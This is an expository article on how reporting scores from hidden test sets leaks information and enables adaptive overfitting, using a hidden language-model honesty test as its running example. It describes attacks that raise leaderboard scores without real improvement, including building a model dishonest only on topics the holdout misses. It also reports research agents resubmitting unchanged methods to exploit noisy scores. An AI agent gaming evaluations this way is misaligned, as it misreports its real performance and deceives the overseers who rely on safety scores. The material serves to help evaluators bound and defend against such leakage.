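# Limiting Feedback from Hidden Test Sets: Bits, Rounded Scores and Query Budgets

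## What is a holdout, and how can reporting its scores leak information?

A holdout is a set of test items that an evaluator keeps hidden from the people whose models it measures. Machine learning researchers usually split their data in two, building a model on the training set and measuring it on the holdout. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. The trick requires independence, meaning that nothing about the hidden items influenced the model. The model's score on them is then a fair estimate of how it will do on new items of the same kind.

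That condition seldom holds for long. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that researchers rarely use a holdout only once. They tune settings against it, check it to decide when to stop training, and test many versions of a model on it to keep the best. Each use makes the next model depend a little on the particular items in the set.

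Public competitions are a clear example of this arrangement. Kaggle, a company that hosts them, lets participants (the submitters) send in repeated attempts, and the company (the evaluator) scores each one on hidden data and publishes the result on a leaderboard. When the competition closes, Kaggle ranks the final entries on data that nobody has used. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, report that the two sets of scores often differ enough to reveal significant overfitting to the reused data. But Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, examined the submission files of one Kaggle competition and found little overfitting.

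### A hidden honesty test

Suppose an evaluator holds 2,000 prompts that each give a language model some reason to mislead. For example, a user might press the model to confirm a false claim or hide a mistake. The evaluator drew the prompts independently from a much larger distribution of such situations. A submitter sends in a model, the model answers every prompt, and a grader marks each answer as honest or not. For simplicity, assume that the grader makes no errors and that a model always answers a given prompt the same way.

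The measured score is the share of honest answers on these 2,000 items. We want to know the true score, which is the share over the whole distribution, but we can't observe it directly.

Even with a single submission, the holdout score will differ from the true score because chance decided which prompts went into the set. The typical size of this sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true score and n is the number of items. With 2,000 items, the error is about 0.7 percentage points, or 13 items, for a model that is honest 90% of the time. It is largest, about 1.1 points, for a model that is honest 50% of the time.

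A stricter statement comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray far from its expected value. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* has the general form. When every item counts as 0 or 1, it reduces to

P(|measured score − true score| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The chance of a miss of ε or more shrinks exponentially with the number of items and with the square of ε. With n = 2,000, the right-hand side equals 5% when ε is 0.0304. So for one model fixed in advance, the measured score lies within about 3.0 points of the true score with at least 95% confidence.

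That margin is cautious because it has to hold for any true score, including the worst case, a model near 50%. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a sharper inequality for right-or-wrong scoring, which narrows the margin by up to a factor of about two when accuracy is far from 50%. For a measured score of 90% on the honesty test, the same kind of calculation gives a margin of roughly 1.8 points instead of 3.0. Both inequalities require the model to be fixed in advance.

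### A list of models and a sequence of models

Suppose first that the submitter writes down 150 models before the evaluator draws a single prompt, and then has all of them scored. A 5% chance of a bad miss for each model is no longer comfortable, since with 150 models some bad miss becomes quite likely. The usual remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. For k models, as Blum and Hardt write it out, the inequality becomes

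P(some model misses by more than ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2nε²).

To keep the total risk at 5%, the evaluator has to accept a wider margin. On the 2,000-item test it widens slowly:

| Models fixed in advance | Margin that covers all of them at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 3.9 points |
| 150 | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 5.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | 6.6 points |

The margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of k, so it is only a little wider for a million models than for a thousand. It covers the whole list at once, so it still holds if the submitter looks at every score and picks the highest. The highest score will tend to be too high by luck. If all 150 models had a true score of 90% and their sampling errors were independent, the best measured score would be a little under two points too high on average. Similar models tend to fail on the same items, so in practice the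 excess would be smaller. The 4.7-point margin already allows for this excess because the submitter is choosing from a known list.

Real submitters do not work from a list. They send in a model, read the score, and decide what to try next. Blum and Hardt define such an adaptive sequence by a rule A that turns everything so far into the next submission:

f_t = A(f_1, R_1, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1}),

where f_t is the t-th model and R_t is the evaluator's answer to it. The rule itself can be completely mechanical. The models it produces nevertheless vary with the holdout, because the answers do. A different draw of 2,000 prompts would have given a different first score, hence perhaps a different second model, and so on down the line.

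Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover a model built using information about the holdout. For any one model, at most one possible holdout in twenty gives a score that is off by more than 3.0 points, but which holdouts do this varies from model to model. A submitter who learns enough about the holdout in use can therefore build a model whose score on it is off by more than 3.0 points.

This can happen in the honesty test without anyone seeing a prompt. Suppose the prompts fall into 1,000 equally common topics, and the submitter starts with a model that is honest on all of them and scores 100%. The submitter then sends in 1,000 variants, each dishonest on a different topic and honest on the rest, and notes which ones lose points. A random draw of 2,000 prompts misses any given topic with a probability of about 13.5%, so about 135 variants lose nothing. The submitter then builds a final model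 that is dishonest on all the missed topics. This model still scores 100% on the test, although its true score is about 86.5%.

The gap of 13.5 points is more than four times the margin for a single fixed model. Each of the 1,000 variants had a true score of 99.9% and a measured score close to it, and the submitter could have written all the variants down in advance. The guarantee failed to cover only the last model, because that model depended on the answers. This can happen without anyone intending it. A search that also rewards some other quality, such as pleasing users, will tend to keep any dishonest habits that don't lower the holdout score.

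Dwork and colleagues compare how much data an evaluator needs to answer m questions accurately with plain averages. A number of items proportional to log m is enough when the analyst fixes the questions beforehand. If the analyst chooses them adaptively, the number has to grow in proportion to m in the worst case. One round of adaptivity is enough to cause this increase, as in the example above, where a single adaptive choice followed 1,000 fixed probes.

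Statisticians encountered this problem long before leaderboards existed. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe a 1983 simulation by the statistician David Freedman. He fitted an equation to variables that had no connection with the outcome, dropped the ones that looked unimportant, and refitted the equation on the same data. The remaining variables then appeared significant. Dwork and colleagues attribute this to what Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call a "garden of forking paths". An analyst runs one series of tests but would have run others if the data had come out differently, and a correct count of the comparisons must include those too.

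The textbook solution is to use fresh data for every new question, but this would make scores on the honesty test too imprecise to be useful. Dividing its 2,000 items among 150 submissions would leave about 13 for each, and Hoeffding's margin for 13 items is about 38 points.

### Bits, transcripts and leakage

An evaluator that has to reuse its items needs to measure how much information about them it has revealed. The natural unit is the bit, the most information that one yes-or-no answer can carry. Two such answers can distinguish four possibilities, and k can distinguish 2^k, so an answer with v possible values carries at most log₂ v bits. An exact score on the honesty test is the number of honest answers out of 2,000. It has 2,001 possible values, from 0 to 2,000, so it can carry just under 11 bits, while a "pass" or "fail" can carry at most one.

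The transcript is the full sequence of answers that the evaluator has given. It can hold up to about 1,645 bits for 150 exact scores, and up to 150 bits for 150 pass-or-fail verdicts. Each sequence of submissions that the feedback could have led to corresponds to a possible transcript, so limiting the number of possible transcripts also limits the number of possible final models. Dwork and colleagues use this limit to recover a guarantee for adaptive submitters.

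These are upper limits on leakage, because much of the information in a score is what the submitter is entitled to learn, namely roughly how honest the model is. Leakage is the rest, the information about the particular holdout items. For example, a measured score of 90.35%, or 1,807 honest answers, shows that the model's honesty rate is near 90% rather than 60%. But the sampling error is about 0.7 points, so the digits after the decimal point mostly reflect which prompts the evaluator happened to draw. Those digits add little to a judgment of the model, but they can help a submitter learn about the test items. In the example with 1,000 topics, the submitter needed to notice changes as small as 0.05 points, the value of a single item.

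This is the reason to coarsen scores, or report fewer distinct values than the exact score allows. The evaluator can round the score, announcing 90% instead of 90.35%, or announce only whether the model passed. Both methods reduce the leak, but they also withhold some legitimate information from the submitter, who may not see a real improvement of 0.3 points.

Leakage can cause adaptive overfitting, which is a gap between the measured and true scores that arises because the submitter chose its submissions adaptively. But a submitter can receive a lot of leaked information without using it, and the score then stays sound. An evaluator usually cannot tell from the transcript alone whether the submitter used the information, because the evaluator has only the measured score.

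### Automated submitters

For most of the history of machine learning, submissions took human effort, which limited their number. AI agents that do research have changed this. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on such agents, treats overfitting as one of their main bottlenecks because an agent that uses the same validation set to guide its search and choose its final answer overfits more as the search goes on. It cites an earlier experiment on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for agents, in which choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gap probably overstates the loss from choosing by validation score, since an agent that chooses by test score also benefits from luck on the test. Noise in running the agents' code also makes the scores less reliable.

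The same pressure now applies to safety metrics. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, in smaller models. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared leaderboard, propose a training method, train the target model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and send the result to a separate evaluator. The evaluator returned a combined safety score, a score for each benchmark, and a pass-or-fail verdict on general capability. In total, the agents produced 1,601 methods. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the experimenters paid human researchers $150 an hour.

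Every agent consulted the leaderboard before its next proposal, so this was an adaptive sequence in Blum and Hardt's sense. Hiding the test examples prevents agents from overfitting to them directly, but the scores can still leak information about them, as the 1,000 topics show. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that an agent never sees the test examples, "so it cannot overfit a benchmark". They are more careful elsewhere in the paper, noting that the agents' best result is the highest of roughly 150 scored methods and therefore "biased upwards".

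Some of the agents deliberately tried to exploit noise. The experimenters flagged 39 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted something unchanged in the hope of a luckier score. These resubmissions relied on real models and graders varying from one run to the next. The honesty test has a different source of error, since a repeated submission there would always get the same mark, but both sources leave the evaluator with an inflated score.

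Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark that the agents never saw, and in all ten failures the top method from the leaderboard beat the untrained model there. This is good evidence that the improvements were at least partly real. It does not show how much the leaderboard scores exaggerated them, since a method can comfortably beat the untrained model and still have a measured score several points above its true one.

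Strict limits on submissions would help, but an evaluator that gives no feedback can't show a researcher, human or automated, whether an idea worked. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let their agents submit without limit and conceded that their test set had in effect become a validation set. The practical question is how much feedback an evaluator can give, between none and unlimited exact scores, before the scores stop being a reliable measure of performance on unseen data.

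## How much can a submitter gain from exact scores alone?

Suppose the evaluator of the honesty test reports exact scores and accepts unlimited submissions. Overfitting is easiest to measure when the submitter's models have no skill. Suppose, then, that each of the 2,000 prompts contains a claim the model has to confirm or deny, and that the submitter has no idea which claims are true, so its models guess at random. Each model's guess depends only on the wording of the prompt, so it always answers a given prompt the same way, and each new model guesses independently of the others. Every such model has a true score of 50%, and so does any combination of them, so any gain over 50% on the holdout is overfitting.

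### Picking the best guess

With a sampling error of 1.1 points, a single guessing model will usually score between 49% and 51%. If the submitter sends in k of them and keeps the one with the highest score, its expected lead over 50% is at most

√(ln k / (2n)).

For 200 models the formula gives 3.6 points, which is slightly too high at this size. The actual average is about 3.1 points, or 61 more honest answers than chance would give. The winning model will still be wrong on half of new prompts.

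This gain grows very slowly with the number of models tried. A submitter can expect a lead of 3.6 points after trying 1,000 guessing models and about 5.4 after trying a million. Each lead is within the margin that the union bound gives for a list of that many models fixed in advance. For 200 models, that margin is 4.7 points.

### Combining the lucky guesses

Blum and Hardt describe a way to gain much more from the same 200 scores. The submitter takes the models that scored above 50% and builds a final model that gives each prompt the answer most of them give. They call this a boosting attack, after the standard technique of combining many weak predictors into a stronger one.

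To see why it works, count each honest answer as +1 and each dishonest answer as −1. A guessing model's total over n items is then zero on average, but it typically lands some distance away, and the average distance is √(2n/π). A model that scored above 50% therefore has an expected total of √(2n/π), spread evenly over the items. Its chance of being right on any one holdout item is

1/2 + 1/√(2πn),

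which is 50.9% on the honesty test. That is a tiny edge, but the votes of many such models add up. With m of them, the expected lead of right votes over wrong ones on an item is m·√(2/(πn)), while the random scatter in that lead is only about √m. The lead grows faster than the scatter, and a normal approximation gives the chance that the majority is right as roughly

1/2 + (1/π)·√(m/n).

About half of the 200 models will score above 50%, so m is about 100 and the gain is about 7 points. The submitter can also use the models that score below 50% by flipping all their yes-or-no predictions, which raises their scores above 50%. Then m equals k, and the gain is (1/π)·√(k/n), or about 10 points.

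| Submissions | Best single model | Vote of the above-chance models | Vote with the others reversed and included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 points | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 50 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 3.1 points | 7.1 points | 9.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.6 points | 15.5 points | 21.4 points |

With ten submissions, the methods gain similar amounts. With 200, the vote that includes the reversed models gains more than three times as much as the best single model, and twice the margin for 200 fixed models. Blum and Hardt prove only the general form of the result, a gain of order √(k/n) with probability at least two-thirds. They also show that the result still holds when the reported scores have small errors, up to about 1/√n, which is 2.2 points on the honesty test.

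They tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. With scores reported to five decimal places, as they were on Kaggle, the combined submission's public score improved rapidly as the number of submissions grew, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%. The attacker didn't need to know which labels counted.

The attack uses only one bit from each exact score, whether it was above or below 50%, so 200 bits are enough for a gain of 10 points. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) presents an attack that also uses the size of each score, by giving more weight to the votes of models further from chance. On the honesty test, weighting the 200 votes this way raises the gain only from 10 points to a little over 12.

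In the voting attack, only the final model depends on the answers, as in the example with 1,000 topics, but more adaptive strategies can't do much better against exact scores. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) shows that if the evaluator reports the measured average to a suitable number of bits, the error for any submitter who adapts at least once is at most of order √(k/n), which the voting attack matches up to a constant factor.

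Real submitters start with models that do better than guessing, so they have less to gain. Suppose a submitter's model is reliably honest on 1,600 of the prompts and guesses on the other 400, for a true score of 90%. The submitter can submit variants that differ only in the guesses and compare each variant's score with the average, which will be about 90%. With 200 variants, the vote gains about 21 points on the 400 doubtful prompts, or a little over 4 points on the whole test, so the model scores about 94% when its true score is 90%. This is less than half the pure guesser's gain, but an evaluator comparing two good models could easily mistake it for progress.

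### How much one answer can hold

An exact score can carry at most log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 11 here. A guessing model's score carries only about 6.5 bits on average, because most such scores fall within a few dozen of 1,000 correct answers.

Even so, a few hundred exact scores can reveal a lot about the answers. If each claim is equally likely to be true or false, the complete list of honest answers contains 2,000 bits. At 11 bits per score, no submitter could be sure of finding the whole list with fewer than 183 scores. Feldman and colleagues cite a classical result by Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showing that, for n items, a number of scores of order n/log n is also enough. That result assumes the submitter knows the items and lacks only the right answers, as in a typical Kaggle competition, while the voting attack works without knowing the items.

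Some metrics can reveal much more in a single score. With log loss, a common example, the model gives a probability for each possible label, and the penalty grows as the probability given to the correct label shrinks. The score is the average penalty, which is a real number, so without rounding there is no limit on how many values it can take.

In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) describes entering a Kaggle competition to sort cervical scans into three categories. Whitehill used fewer than 100 log-loss scores to work out all 512 test labels, without training a model on the scans. This earned a perfect loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard. When Kaggle ranked the final entries on a larger set, Whitehill's entry dropped to 225th because it contained only uniform guesses for the new scans.

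The labels in that competition held about 811 bits, so each score revealed about 8 bits on average. An exact accuracy on 512 items could reveal up to 9 bits, so the metric's capacity alone doesn't explain the result. Log loss also made the labels much easier to work out from the scores.

*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proved that a single log-loss score, reported with unlimited precision, can reveal every label in the test set, for any finite number of classes. With limited precision, the attacker needs more scores. The paper also describes attacks that still work when the evaluator adds noise to the scores, provided the attacker knows a limit on the size of the error.

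An evaluator can limit the capacity of log loss by restricting both its range and its precision. Competitions often keep probabilities away from 0 and 1, with a minimum of, for example, 10⁻¹⁵. If the evaluator then reports the loss to five decimal places, there are about 3.5 million possible scores, or 22 bits, which is still twice the capacity of an exact accuracy score on the honesty test.

### Tests with many possible answers

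All the gains in the table assume two possible answers per item. Feldman and colleagues asked what happens when there are m, each equally likely to be right. A guessing model then scores 1/m on average, and luck moves its score by only about 1/√(mn), so the submitter has less luck to exploit. They proved that the possible gain from k exact scores is at most of order

max{√(k·log n/(mn)), k·log n/n}.

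Their own efficient attack fell short of this limit. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, gave an efficient attack that reaches it, apart from logarithmic factors. As long as k is below about n/m, to achieve a given gain a submitter needs roughly m times as many submissions as with yes-or-no labels. With 1,000 classes, the number of submissions needed grows by a factor of several hundred, even though specifying a label takes only about 10 bits, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no label. Once k passes n/m, the possible gain grows in proportion to k/n whatever the number of classes.

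Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, starting from standard models that were right about 75% of the time. Their best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. On the honesty test, the voting attack gains about 10 points with 200 submissions, which is the same ratio of submissions to items. Part of the difference comes from the starting model, which left fewer images in doubt. The large number of classes gave limited protection, because the more effective attacks removed much of it by using the model's ranking to narrow each image down to a few likely classes.

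The possible gain therefore depends on how many answers the submitter still considers plausible for each item. Feldman and colleagues suggest treating m as this number in practice, and n as the number of items that are hard to classify. A safety test that accepts free text may still have few plausible answers, and so offer little protection. If the model can either admit a mistake or hide it, and the submitter is unsure which the grader will accept, m is two.

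### Limits on any evaluator

So far the evaluator has reported the measured score. It could instead use another method, such as adding noise or refusing to answer some queries precisely, but two theorems limit what any such method can achieve. Both concern statistical queries, which are requests for the share of the whole distribution that has some yes-or-no property. For example, a query might request the share of prompts that a model answers honestly, and the correct answer is the model's true score. The evaluator succeeds if every answer is within a small fixed margin of the truth.

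*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient evaluator with n items can do this for slightly more than n³ adaptively chosen queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the number to about n². It can't be lowered much further, because Dwork and colleagues had already found an efficient method that handles nearly n² queries.

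In both proofs, the submitter uses the answers to discover which items the evaluator holds. The method comes from fingerprinting codes, which publishers can use to trace pirated films. Each customer receives a copy with slightly different marks, and the marks in a pirated copy identify a customer who supplied it. In the proofs, the possible test items correspond to the customers and the evaluator's answers to the pirated copy, so the answers reveal which items the evaluator holds. Hardt and Ullman's submitter needs about n² queries to identify each item, and so about n³ to identify nearly all of them. Steinke and Ullman reduce the total to about n² with an adaptive code that excludes each item from later queries once it has been identified. Once the submitter knows nearly all the items, it can choose a query whose average on those items is far from its average on the whole distribution.

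The proofs depend on some strong assumptions:

- The submitter knows the distribution from which the evaluator drew the items, though not which items it drew. In Hardt and Ullman's setup, the submitter even chooses the distribution.
- The evaluator has limited computing power, and one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. The submitter uses encryption to keep the evaluator from learning about the distribution from the queries themselves.
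- The items are complex enough that the number of possible items grows faster than any fixed power of n. Otherwise a large enough sample would resemble the whole distribution, and every answer would be accurate.

If the items are much more complex, with about n² binary features each, Steinke and Ullman's limit needs no cryptographic assumption and holds even for an evaluator with unlimited computing power.

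*Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) points out an obvious objection to assuming that the submitter knows the distribution: an analyst who already knows it has little reason to ask about it. That paper has a separate party choose the distribution and shows that the problem remains hard for an analyst with no prior knowledge of it, under the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is secure. The objection is also weaker for leaderboards than for science, because a submitter to the honesty test may know how honest its model is and simply want a higher score.

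At the scale of the honesty test, n² is 4 million, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods in total. The theorems leave out constants, so 4 million is not a precise threshold. A more detailed bound also accounts for the margin of error α. According to *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026), earlier results imply that an evaluator needs a number of items of at least the order of

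min(√k, √log|U|)/α + 1/α²,

where |U| is the number of possible items. For 200 queries and a margin of 3 points, this comes to about 1,600 items if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors and assume that the prompts are reasonably complex. The bound therefore doesn't rule out 200 accurate answers from 2,000 items, but whether any evaluator can match it in general is an open question.

Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that a submitter with unlimited computing power can force any evaluator without its own source of randomness into an error of more than 10 points after on the order of n·log n queries. They also showed, under another standard cryptographic assumption, that such an evaluator can accurately answer about n² queries from a submitter with realistic computing power by using its sample to generate numbers that look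 random.

All these limits apply to an evaluator that must answer every query accurately. Blum and Hardt's Ladder rule avoids them because it has to keep only the best score so far accurate. It publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats that best score.

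## Why does the number of bits revealed limit overfitting?

The attacks described so far give a lower bound on how much a submitter can gain. An evaluator also needs an upper bound, a margin of error that holds for every submitter, including one whose strategy nobody has anticipated. Dwork and colleagues proved such a bound in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. At a given confidence level, it depends only on the size of the holdout and the number of different transcripts the evaluator could have produced.

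### From an adaptive sequence to a fixed list

Suppose the evaluator of the honesty test answers only "pass" or "fail". The submitter's first model does not depend on which prompts the evaluator drew. The second model depends on the first verdict, so it is one of two possibilities, and the third is one of four. After b verdicts, there are 2^b possible sequences of verdicts, and the submitter's rule assigns one final model to each.

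The final model must therefore come from a list of at most 2^b models. The draw of prompts affects only which model on the list the submitter reaches. The union bound covers the list as long as it is settled before the evaluator draws the prompts, even if nobody writes it down and the evaluator doesn't know the submitter's rule.

The proof has four steps:

1. Pick any transcript y, and let f_y be the model it leads to. Since y is fixed, f_y doesn't depend on the holdout, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that its measured score misses its true score by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).
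2. If the submitter's actual final model misses by more than ε, then at least one model on the list does, because the final model is on the list.
3. By the union bound, the probability that any model on the list misses by more than ε is at most 2^b · 2·exp(−2nε²).
4. Set this equal to δ, the risk the evaluator is willing to accept, and solve for ε:

ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

The table applies the formula to the honesty test, with n = 2,000 and δ = 5%. For comparison, the last column gives the average gain from the voting attack, which needs one bit from each score.

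| Bits revealed | Possible transcripts | Margin at 95% confidence | Average gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 points | none |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.2 points | about 2 points |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 9.8 points | about 5 points |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 13.5 points | about 7 points |
| 200 | about 10^60 | 18.9 points | about 10 points |

Ten bits can single out one model from 1,024, so the margin for ten bits is almost the same as for 1,000 models fixed in advance. Each further bit doubles the number of models that can be singled out, so the margin grows with the square root of the number of bits.

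Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% widens the margin after 100 bits only slightly, from 13.5 to 13.7 points. The sharper inequality for right-or-wrong scoring narrows the margin here too. With it, a model that scores 90% on the test set has a true score of at least about 80% after 100 bits of feedback, and at least about 86.6% after 10 bits.

The margin covers the final model. To cover every earlier model too, it needs to allow for at most one extra bit, because all the branches together contain 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(b−1) earlier models, which is fewer than 2^b.

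Dwork and colleagues state the theorem more generally. For each possible transcript y, let R(y) be the set of holdouts on which an error occurs after that transcript. The error can be a large gap between measured and true score, or a false claim of statistical significance. If a random holdout falls in any given R(y) with probability at most β, then the probability of an error after the transcript the evaluator actually produces is at most β times the number of possible transcripts. Ten verdicts allow 1,024 transcripts, so a submitter who uses them to choose which two models to compare, and wants at most a 5% risk of a false claim, must test the comparison at a significance level of 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

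This theorem applies to any kind of model, whereas classical learning theory usually gets its guarantees by limiting which kinds a submitter may choose from. The margin is the same for a model with ten parameters as for one with a trillion, and it holds even if submitters have unlimited computing power, whatever their intentions.

### The price of a bit

Solving the same formula for n gives the number of items an evaluator needs to guarantee a margin of τ:

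n ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2τ²).

Each bit therefore costs ln 2/(2τ²) items, on top of the items needed for a single model with no feedback.

| Guaranteed margin | Items needed with no feedback | Items per bit | Bits that 2,000 items allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1,153 | 217 | 3 |
| 5 points | 738 | 139 | 9 |
| 10 points | 184 | 35 | 52 |
| 15 points | 82 | 15 | 124 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of test items needed for each bit revealed. Even with no feedback, guaranteeing a 3-point margin would take about 2,050 items, more than the honesty test has.

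Reusing a holdout still requires far fewer items than collecting fresh data for each model, if the answers are coarse. With a 5-point guarantee, 50 pass-or-fail verdicts require about 7,700 items in total. Testing 50 models on separate fresh samples of 738 items would require about 36,900.

An exact score on 2,000 items counts as 11 bits, which corresponds to about 1,520 items at the 5-point rate, twice the size of a fresh sample. This overstates the number of items needed, because the theorem counts every value a score could take, including values that almost never occur. Still, it shows that counting bits can justify reusing a test set only when the evaluator reports much less than the exact score.

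### Why bits add up across rounds

If the first answer has v₁ possible values and the second has v₂, there are at most v₁ × v₂ possible transcripts. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the bits add. An evaluator who gives one exact score (at most 11 bits) and 20 verdicts (1 bit each) reveals at most 31 bits, regardless of the order.

This holds however the submitter uses the early answers to design later submissions. Choosing a different second model changes what the second answer means, but that answer still has only two possible values. No calculation on the answers can turn 2^b transcripts into more than 2^b models.

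Dwork and colleagues contrast this with older guarantees based on stability, the property that an algorithm's output changes little when one data item changes. A chain of stable steps, each chosen based on the last, can be unstable as a whole. To use one of those guarantees, an evaluator would have to know how the submitter links the steps together, but the evaluator can add up bits without knowing anything about the submitter.

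The total number of bits includes all feedback given to everyone who shares the holdout's results, for as long as the holdout is in use. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, five agents read the same leaderboard for each type of bad behaviour. A model proposed by any of them could depend on the scores of all five, so the total includes all those scores.

The answers must also have a finite number of possible values. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives an example in which two queries are enough to overfit when the evaluator reports averages with unlimited precision. The analyst designs the first query so that the final digits of its average encode every item in the dataset. The second query assigns 1 to those items and 0 to anything else, so its average is 1 on the dataset and close to 0 on the whole distribution.

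### How close the bound is to the best attacks

Without the small confidence term, the margin is √(b ln 2/(2n)), or 0.59·√(b/n). The voting attack gains an average of (1/π)·√(b/n), or 0.32·√(b/n). The theorem's margin is therefore 1.85 times the attack's average gain, for any holdout size n and any number of bits b well below n. Because the attack's gain also grows as √(b/n), no better proof could replace the square root with something that grows more slowly.

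A factor of 1.85 in the margin corresponds to a factor of about 3.4 in the number of bits revealed. The bound rules out an average gain of 5 points on the honesty test until the evaluator has revealed about 14 bits, while the voting attack needs about 50 bits to achieve that gain.

Part of this gap exists because votes use bits inefficiently. Suppose the submitter sends in 1,024 guessing models together, and the evaluator names only the best one. That answer has 1,024 possible values, so it carries 10 bits. The winner leads by about 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 points for a vote based on ten one-bit answers. The bound for 10 bits is 4.2 points. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, note that when the scores are normally distributed, the best model's lead approaches this bound as the list grows.

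So any bound much smaller than Dwork and colleagues' has to use information beyond the number of bits, such as what the answers are about or how predictable they are.

### Max-information

Counting transcripts treats every answer as if it revealed as much as it could. Several later measures are based on how much the transcript changes the probability of each possible holdout. This change is the base-2 logarithm of a ratio: the holdout's probability after the submitter has seen the transcript, divided by its probability before. A value of 3 means that the transcript has made that holdout eight times as likely.

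Dwork and colleagues define *max-information* as the largest value this logarithm can take for any holdout and any transcript. If max-information is k, any bad event is at most 2^k times as likely as it would be if the transcript had come from an independent holdout. This is the same kind of guarantee as before, with k in place of b.

In its pure form, max-information can be much larger than the number of bits in the answer. Suppose a model would pass on only one in a million possible draws of the holdout. If it does pass, each holdout it would pass on becomes a million times as likely as before, so this one-bit verdict has about 20 bits of max-information.

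Dwork and colleagues handle such cases by allowing exceptions with a small total probability β, and they call the result β-approximate max-information. They prove that it is at most b + log₂(1/β) for a transcript of at most b bits. Transcripts that each have a probability below β/2^b may be extremely revealing, but their total probability is at most β. Seeing any other transcript can multiply the probability of a particular holdout set by at most 2^b/β.

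Using max-information weakens the guarantee a little. On the honesty test, the margin at 95% confidence rises from 5.2 to 6.1 points for 10 bits, and from 13.5 to 13.9 for 100 bits. In return, the evaluator can give some coarse answers and some noisy ones and keep a single total. This works because differential privacy also limits max-information, and both max-information and the exceptions β add up across adaptive rounds.

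The guarantee can fail when an evaluator freely combines short answers with the looser, "approximate" form of differential privacy, according to earlier work cited in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019).

### Mutual information and the average error

Mutual information is the average of the same logarithm whose largest value is max-information. Russo and Zou use it to study an analyst who looks at data and then decides which of many estimates to report. They prove that the average bias of the reported estimate is at most σ·√(2I/n), where σ measures how widely a single item's value can vary and I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the estimates. For items that count as 0 or 1, σ is at most one half, so the bound becomes √(I ln 2/(2n)) with I measured in bits.

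When I equals b, this is the 0.59·√(b/n) from above. But I can be far smaller than b, because an answer that the submitter could have predicted reveals almost nothing about the holdout. For example, a model with a true score of 91.3% would miss a pass mark of 90% on only about 2% of possible holdouts, so the verdict reveals less than 0.15 bits on average. If the pass mark were 80%, the model would pass on almost every holdout, and the verdict would reveal almost no information.

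Russo and Zou show the same effect in a simulation with 1,000 estimates, 999 of them pure noise and one with a real signal. The analyst always reported the largest estimate. As the signal grew stronger, the analyst picked the real one more often regardless of the noise, and both the information used and the bias fell. This may be why a leaderboard does less harm when one submission is clearly the best.

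Their bound also leaves out information that has no bearing on the scores. For instance, an analyst might choose the variable with the largest variance and then report its average. That choice can depend heavily on the dataset, but for normally distributed data it creates no bias, because the sample variance is independent of the sample average.

*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) bounds the generalization error in terms of the mutual information between the dataset and the algorithm's output. This extends the result from a finite list of possible models to an infinite one, as *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018) explains.

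*The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) describes a later refinement that measures the information about each item separately. Suppose the evaluator announces only whether the number of honest answers is odd or even. This reveals one bit about the holdout, but almost nothing about any single prompt. The refined bound is then close to zero, which is correct because the submitter can't use that bit to raise the average score.

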